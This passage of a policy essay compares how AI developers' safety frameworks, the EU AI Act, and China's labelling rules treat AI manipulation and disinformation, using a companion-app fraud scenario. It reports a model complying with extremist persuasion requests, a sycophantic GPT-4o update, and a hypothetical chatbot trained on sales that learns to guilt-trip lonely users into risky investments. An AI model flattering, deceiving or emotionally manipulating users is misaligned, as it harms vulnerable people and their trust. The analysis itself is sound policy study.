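3. If the model has reached the threshold, they add safeguards, such as training it to refuse and monitoring accounts. They test these and write a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.
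4. An internal governance body has to accept that argument before the model goes to outside users.

For misuse risks, the last two steps apply only to external release, so the company could keep developing a highly manipulative model and using it internally. It may also consider whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards when it judges the remaining risk. This is a sensible way to estimate how much harm one more model would add, but if every developer did it, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest.

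Google DeepMind calls the manipulation threshold exploratory because research on severe manipulation is at an early stage. It recommends protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminals. It argues against costlier security because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. The framework's lower thresholds, for harm that is significant but not severe, so far cover only weapons and misalignment. A chatbot that persuaded a few hundred people to hand over their savings would probably not reach any threshold, though Google's other safety policies might cover it.

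Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was more manipulative than material made without generative AI, but not significantly more than earlier models, and that it did not reach the alert level for manipulation. The assessment focuses on outcome harm, which includes economic, physical, psychological and societal damage, rather than process harm. The model did reach the alert level for cybersecurity after solving 11 of 12 hard challenges, so the company kept extra safeguards in place.

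Comparisons with earlier models can miss gradual change. If each of five generations were two points more persuasive than the last, each increase might not be statistically significant on its own, but the total would be ten points. A fixed alert level guards against this unless the company raises it, which the framework allows if the company judges that a model is still far from the threshold.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still classifies manipulation as misuse, with its own threat models, assessment and outside testing. However, the chapter on safeguards against misuse covers cyberattacks and weapons and has no section on manipulation. Google did initially withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

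Google's own staff make most of these judgments. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version of the framework, welcomes the lower thresholds but criticizes the limited external accountability.

### Ability and willingness

A threshold for what a model can do does not measure what it will agree to do. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked recent models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalization and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models refused nearly all the extreme requests. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request without having to be tricked.

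The same model had stayed below Google's alert level three months earlier. The two findings are compatible, since a model can be willing to write extremist propaganda without being unusually good at it. But they show that a company's list of risks is a poor guide to how its products behave. Google's model complied even though Google had a manipulation threshold, while OpenAI's model mostly refused even though OpenAI had removed persuasion from its equivalent framework.

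### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four dangerous capabilities. OpenAI could not release a model if its risk in any of the four was still "high" after safeguards. Persuasion never blocked a release, although OpenAI rated its o1 model "medium" for persuasion in 2024.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm has to be either sudden or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasion fits these criteria poorly because its effects are usually gradual, propaganda is very old, and researchers can measure a change of opinion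 much more easily than the harm that follows.

The criteria don't settle the matter, though, because a country can't easily rerun an election if it learns a year later that a secret campaign changed the result. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a problem for society and regulators, or deal with it in its rules for models and users (Fortune, 2025).

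OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company now addresses persuasion in three ways. It uses the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, to guide training, restricts customers' use of its models for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates misuse such as covert influence operations. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar division, in which the Preparedness Framework covers dangerous capabilities and the Model Spec covers intended behaviour.

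In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully follow it. A year later, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, October 2026). A manipulative answer could violate all of them, but honesty and human agency are the most relevant. The new version relies more on the model's judgment and has fewer detailed rules about style. This may help with forms of manipulation that nobody foresaw, but makes it harder for an outsider to show that a particular answer broke a rule.

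OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update about ten days after it dropped persuasion from the framework. Keeping the category would probably not have stopped the update, because the old tests measured how well a model could change people's minds, and flattery mostly tells people they are already right. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour, including deception, as a reason to block a launch even when it could not measure the problem precisely. A harm moved from "capability" to "behaviour" can therefore still delay a product, but the decision rests on a looser standard than a published threshold.

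### How Anthropic divides the same harms

Anthropic applies different standards to manipulation by its model, Claude, and to users' requests for help with work that involves manipulation. Its constitution, a January 2026 document describing how Claude should behave, tells Claude not to deceive people or influence them in ways that bypass their reasoning. These rules cover Claude's own conduct. If a novelist wants a manipulative speech for a villain, or a researcher wants a survey of propaganda techniques, Claude isn't trying to deceive the person it is talking to, so it is supposed to weigh the likely harm of helping.

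The company's usage policy binds customers. The version that took effect in September 2025 separately prohibits fraud and predatory practices, spreading misinformation, and undermining democratic processes. An influence operation could break several of these rules at once. This overlap matters less than it would in a database because breaking any of the rules has much the same consequence, losing access.

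Anthropic's system cards follow a similar division, with tests for deception and sycophancy under alignment and tests of responses to harmful requests under safeguards. A Claude model that flattered its users would therefore fail different tests from one that wrote propaganda on request. Walter put both failures under alignment, but the developer would need to change different parts of the training to fix them.

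### What the European Union bans

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. Under Article 5, nobody may sell or use an AI system in the EU if all of the following are true:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
- Its objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
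- As a result, they make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. The system must again materially distort behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, but the technique need not be hidden or deceptive. Both bans have applied since February 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

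The requirement of significant harm excludes much that philosophers would call manipulation. A tutoring chatbot that praises a mediocre essay may deceive the student, but the harm is usually small. A companion app that begs a user to stay another ten minutes is probably excluded too, unless the lost sleep and isolation add up over months. The Act's preamble also states that ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

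The law is less demanding about intent. According to the preamble, the harm need not be intended, and "objective or effect" can cover a distortion that the company did not want. But unless a technique is subliminal, it must be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive. A company whose chatbot learned from user ratings to guilt-trip people could argue that nobody chose that technique on purpose. A regulator could reply that the company saw what the chatbot was doing and kept it running. The regulator's argument would be easier to make about the second year after release than about the first week.

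### The code for the largest models

The Act imposes different duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must assess and reduce large-scale risks. It presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. It requires signatories to consider four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

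The code covers models that could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, particularly through long conversations in which people don't notice the influence. Article 5 applies to a system that is harming people or is likely to, and the usual remedy is to take it off the market. Before anyone has misused a model, the code requires its developer to assess what it could do, decide how much risk is acceptable, and not release the model if the risk is higher.

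The code helps explain why companies have converged on the same list. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drafted a sample framework for developers with these four risks as its main categories. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation as a "dual-use" capability, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI also signed the code, three months after it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, so it still has to assess manipulation for the EU. The duties for new models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

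### Duties to disclose and mark

Article 50 of the AI Act deals with origin rather than harm. Its main duties for chatbots and media generators are:

| Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|
| Company that supplies a chatbot | Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious |
| Company that supplies a generator | Mark its text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them as AI-made |
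| Organisation that publishes a deepfake | Disclose that AI made or altered it |
| Organisation that publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Disclose this, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility |

The organisation can disclose obviously artistic or satirical deepfakes in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. The duties to disclose deepfakes and AI-written text do not apply to individuals acting privately, so this law does not require a man who posts a fake video of his neighbour as a joke to label it, though he may be breaking other laws.

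Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026, with an extension for only one of the duties in the table. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed giving companies whose generators were already on the market until February 2027 to add machine-readable marks. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 on an earlier deadline of 2 December 2026. On that timetable, the marking duty now covers both old and new generators.

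These duties are easier to apply than Article 5 because an inspector can check for a label without working out whether anyone suffered harm. They also achieve less because they cover only one part of Walter's third category, whether a machine made something, and mostly leave aside whether it is true.

### China's labels

China's rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025, almost a year before Article 50. They require a label that people can see or hear, such as a caption on a video or a spoken notice in an audio clip. They also require a second label in the file's metadata that identifies the content as AI-made and names the service that produced it.

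The main difference from the EU is that platforms that distribute the material must look for these labels. If a platform finds a record in the metadata, it must tell users that the item is AI-generated. If it finds no record but the poster declares the item to be AI-made, it marks the item as possibly AI-generated. If the poster declares nothing but the platform detects signs of AI, it marks the item as suspected of being AI-generated. The rules also forbid removing or forging labels.

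Because detectors are unreliable, the graded labels represent their results more accurately than a simple yes or no would. But a platform that fears punishment has a reason to mark too many items as suspected, and the label could then discredit a genuine video of an official taking a bribe. China's system also covers items that the EU's would miss, because it requires individual users to declare what they post.

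### A companion with a stolen voice

Suppose a retired man in Lyon talks every evening to a companion app that uses a famous actor's voice, cloned without the actor's consent. The app's operator has told the chatbot to win users' trust and then recommend a property fund that does not exist. After two months, the chatbot tells him it worries about his future and urges him to invest, and he loses €40,000.

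| Rule | Question | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's threshold | Could the model add harm on a severe scale? | One victim doesn't show this |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules for customers | Is a customer using the model for fraud? | Yes, so the developer can cut off the operator |
| Article 5, manipulation | Did deception lead to a harmful decision? | Yes |
| Article 5, vulnerability | Did the app exploit his age, disability or situation? | Not on the basis of loneliness alone |
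| EU code of practice | Could the model distort the behaviour of large populations? | Only if such scams could spread widely |
| Article 50 | Did he know that he was dealing with an AI and a synthetic voice? | A breach only if the app hid this |
| China's labelling rules, if the app were Chinese | Did the audio carry the required labels? | A breach only if it did not |

The Article 5 ban on manipulation fits this case well. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give a similar example, a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to impersonate a friend or relative and defraud someone. The ban on exploiting vulnerability is hard to apply. Under the guidelines, loneliness is not a "specific social or economic situation", because anyone can experience it. The ban could apply because of the man's age if the operator had targeted old people who were less able to recognise the scam.

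A notice at the start of each call that the voice is synthetic would satisfy much of Article 50 but might do little for the victim. He may know that he isn't talking to the actor and still trust the companion, because he has talked to it every evening for two months. He loses his savings because of a false claim about the fund, which the notice wouldn't correct.

Ordinary law also matters more here than the table suggests. The operator has committed fraud, and the actor could sue over the voice. The AI Act is unlikely to deter a criminal who ignores fraud law, especially one in another country. The developer of the underlying model could act fastest if it notices the pattern, unless the operator runs a downloaded model on his own computers.

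The AI Act would make more difference if nobody had planned a fraud. Suppose the fund exists, is legal but very risky, and pays the app a commission. The operator trains the chatbot to increase sales, and it learns to sound hurt because this gets lonely users to invest. There may be no fraud to prosecute and no malicious customer to ban, so a framework that treats manipulation as misuse has no obvious culprit, although this version of the story most resembles misalignment. Article 5 could still apply, subject to the argument about "purposefully", because it covers a system's effect as well as its objective. The developer would then have to change what it rewards in training.

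### Nobody in particular is responsible for lost trust

If newspapers report the scam, some readers may start to doubt genuine voice messages from their families. None of the rules above holds any one developer responsible for this doubt. Article 5 applies only if the system distorted a person's decision and that person or someone else suffered harm. Article 50 and the Chinese rules require labels, and a company that attaches them complies even if the public grows more suspicious.

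The EU's rules for the largest models come closest to covering loss of media veracity, because their definition of systemic risk includes harm to "society as a whole". A developer may therefore have to consider how its model could damage public debate. But each developer assesses only its own model, and people's distrust of media may come from a dozen voice generators, years of films and a few alarming articles. A regulator who wanted to fine one company would have to show how much of the distrust that company had caused. The EU's Digital Services Act extends some responsibility to very large platforms by requiring them to assess their effects on civic discourse, but each platform also examines only its own service.

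This gap is partly reasonable, since even an honestly labelled film can make people doubt genuine recordings. Measures against a general loss of trust, such as a shared system for signing recordings, have to involve many companies.

### The free-speech objection

A law against disinformation requires someone to decide what is false, and governments have an interest in the answer. Singapore's 2019 law lets a minister order people to attach a correction to a statement the minister considers false. They can appeal to a court, but only after asking the minister to reconsider, and they must comply in the meantime. Several of the first orders went to opposition politicians and parties.

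Even well-meaning officials might suppress a true report of a failing bank to prevent a panic. Platforms are likely to remove more true reports if they face fines only for leaving false ones up. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election material because it violated the constitutional protection of free speech. One challenger had made a parody of a campaign advertisement with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice.

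Defenders of regulation can reply that courts already judge truth and falsehood in cases of fraud, libel and perjury, and few people regard this as censorship. Those laws are narrow, because the prosecutor or plaintiff has to prove a specific falsehood, and usually some fault or harm, before an independent judge. Articles 5 and 50 of the AI Act also don't need an official definition of disinformation. Article 5 depends on how a system influenced someone and the harm it did them, and Article 50 on whether AI made the item, so officials don't have to decide whether a claim is true, such as an allegation that a politician took a bribe.

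The reply is strong for fraud but weaker for politics. To apply the term "deceptive techniques", someone must still identify a deception, and "significant harm" could become a matter of opinion if a government regarded losing an election as harm. Compulsory labels also affect speech, since a satirist may not want to label a parody as AI-made. Whether a label is neutral depends on the system in which it is used. In China, the authorities that require platforms to identify AI-made videos also require AI-generated content to follow "socialist core values", so a label can make it easier to find and remove criticism.

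The companion app raises few of these difficulties. To convict its operator, a court would have to find that the property fund did not exist and that he knew it. Courts have long experience with such questions.
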